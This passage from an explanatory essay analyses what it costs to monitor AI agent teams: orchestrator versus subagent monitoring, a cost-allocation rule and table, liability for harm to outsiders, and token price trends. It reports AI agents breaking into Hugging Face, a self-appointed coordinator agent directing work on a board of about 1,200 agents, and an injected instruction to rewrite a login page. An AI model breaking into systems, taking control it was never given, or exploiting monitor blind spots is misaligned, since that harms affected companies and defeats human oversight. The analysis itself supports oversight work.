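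### Why an orchestrator may be cheap to watch

The strongest component can cost less to monitor than weaker ones, because an orchestrator may write far less than its subagents. Suppose the software team's orchestrator writes 20,000 tokens of plans and orders, while each of its three subagents writes 400,000 tokens of searches, edits and test results. The orchestrator produces 1.6% of the text. Even if its monitor costs ten times as much per token as the subagents' monitor, monitoring the orchestrator costs a sixth as much as monitoring the three subagents together.

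METR's investigation includes a real example of how much one coordinator can influence. An agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] organised much of the early work on a message board used by about 1,200 agents. During its active periods, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled at random had at some point received work that originated with it. Its transcript would have been an excellent one to read closely, but no person had made it the coordinator, so OpenAI could not have known in advance to choose it. The software team does not have this problem, because it knows which of its agents is the orchestrator.

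The saving shrinks if the monitor needs more context. An order to rewrite the login page may look sensible if the monitor's input doesn't show that the reading subagent's evidence came from a stranger. Having the expensive monitor read everything all four agents wrote would cost 61 times as much as having it read only the orchestrator's text. The team could give it summaries of the subagents' work instead, but a summary might omit the crucial detail.

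No group of agents is cheap to monitor, either, if every subagent runs on the strongest model. A single internal OpenAI model ran about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. In such a system, an orchestrator that produces little output makes only its own plans cheaper to monitor, because each subagent can still take actions that are hard to recognise as harmful.

### When better models are harder to monitor

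A more capable agent may lower k, the effectiveness of each pass in the allocation rule. The table shows how this changes the team's total cost if the expected daily loss L stays at $1,000 and the price of a pass c stays at $20. The total includes the passes and the harm that still gets through.

| k | Best number of passes | Daily spend on passes | Loss averted | Total daily cost | Daily saving from halving L |
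|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4 | $129 | 96% | $169 | $28 |
| 0.1 | 16.1 | $322 | 80% | $522 | $139 |
| 0.05 | 18.3 | $367 | 60% | $767 | $277 |
| 0.02 | 0 | $0 | 0% | $1,000 | $500 |

When k falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the team should spend two and a half times as much on monitoring but will still suffer five times as much harm. Monitoring should therefore increase with a model's capability only up to a point.

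The rule also limits spending. The daily spend is c × ln(Lk/c) / k, which equals L × ln(u) / u, where u = Lk/c. This is largest when u equals e, about 2.72, so the spend can never exceed L/e, or about 37% of the expected loss, whatever a pass costs and however well it works. For the release subagent, with an expected loss of $1,000 a day, the limit is $368 a day, so a team spending $600 a day would be overspending under the rule.

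Restricting the agent's authority becomes more valuable as monitoring gets weaker. Suppose the team halves the stakes by letting the release subagent ship each new version to only half the customers until an engineer has checked it. With an effective monitor, this saves $28 a day, which may not be worth the trouble. It saves $139 a day at k = 0.1 and $500 at k = 0.02.

Using a weaker model can also be worthwhile. If a less capable model brings k back from 0.1 to 0.5, the total cost falls from $522 to $169 a day, so the stronger model is worth using only if its work is worth at least $353 a day more. The weaker model may make more mistakes, but even if that doubled the expected loss, the total would rise only to $196, because the monitor would catch most of the extra mistakes. The $196 figure is too low if the monitor has blind spots.

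A stronger monitor might raise k but also cost more. In the formula, the total cost depends on the monitor only through c/k, the price of a pass divided by its effectiveness, so a monitor that costs five times as much per pass is worth buying if it is more than five times as effective. The stronger monitor might also catch kinds of harm that the cheaper one never would, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

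### Who pays, and whether falling prices help

The company that runs an agent pays to monitor it, but others may suffer if it does harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that constantly monitoring agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" and that he was "not really sure" why any leading developer wouldn't do it.

A company that bears only part of the loss has too little reason to monitor. Suppose an agent's expected loss is $1,000 a day, of which $300 falls on the company and $700 on outsiders. With k = 0.1, the company minimizes its own costs with four passes a day, which leaves an expected loss of $667. If it also counted the outsiders' losses, it would choose sixteen passes, which would cut the expected loss to $200. If its own share were $200 or less, it would not monitor. With a more effective monitor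 (k = 0.5), it would stop monitoring only if its share were $40 or less. Making companies liable for the harm their agents do to outsiders therefore matters most for the models that are hardest to monitor.

Customers also pay for monitoring. Anthropic acknowledged that its first classifiers made its models more expensive to use, so people with harmless requests bore part of the cost of stopping dangerous ones. In METR's case, OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR took no payment. This kept the investigation affordable for a nonprofit, but evaluators who cannot pay such bills depend on the companies they investigate. METR wrote that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

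Falling model prices may not reduce the total cost of monitoring if agents produce much more text. besthub.dev's *How Ignoring API Limits Led to a $500 Million AI Bill* reports that China's daily token use has grown a thousandfold since early 2024, to more than 140 trillion. If that took about two years, the price of reading a token would have needed to fall 32-fold each year to keep the cost of reading everything constant. Most of those tokens may be unrelated to agents, so the figure shows only how quickly volume can grow. Prices can also rise. The same article reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026 while usage surged.

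Whether monitoring is worthwhile also depends on why an agent writes more. When k is 0.02, monitoring isn't worthwhile at $20 a pass. If the price falls to $2, the best number of passes rises from zero to 115 a day, and the total daily cost drops from $1,000 to $330, assuming that so many passes keep finding new problems. If the agent then writes ten times as much text, a pass over its work costs $20 again. Monitoring is no longer worthwhile if the agent is taking ten times as many steps to do the same job. It is still worthwhile if the agent is doing ten times as many jobs with the same stakes, because the possible loss has also grown tenfold.

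Cheaper tokens also don't reduce non-computing costs. The senior engineer still charges $300 for a two-hour review, and if agents complete ten times as many changes that only she can check, the team needs ten times as much of her time.
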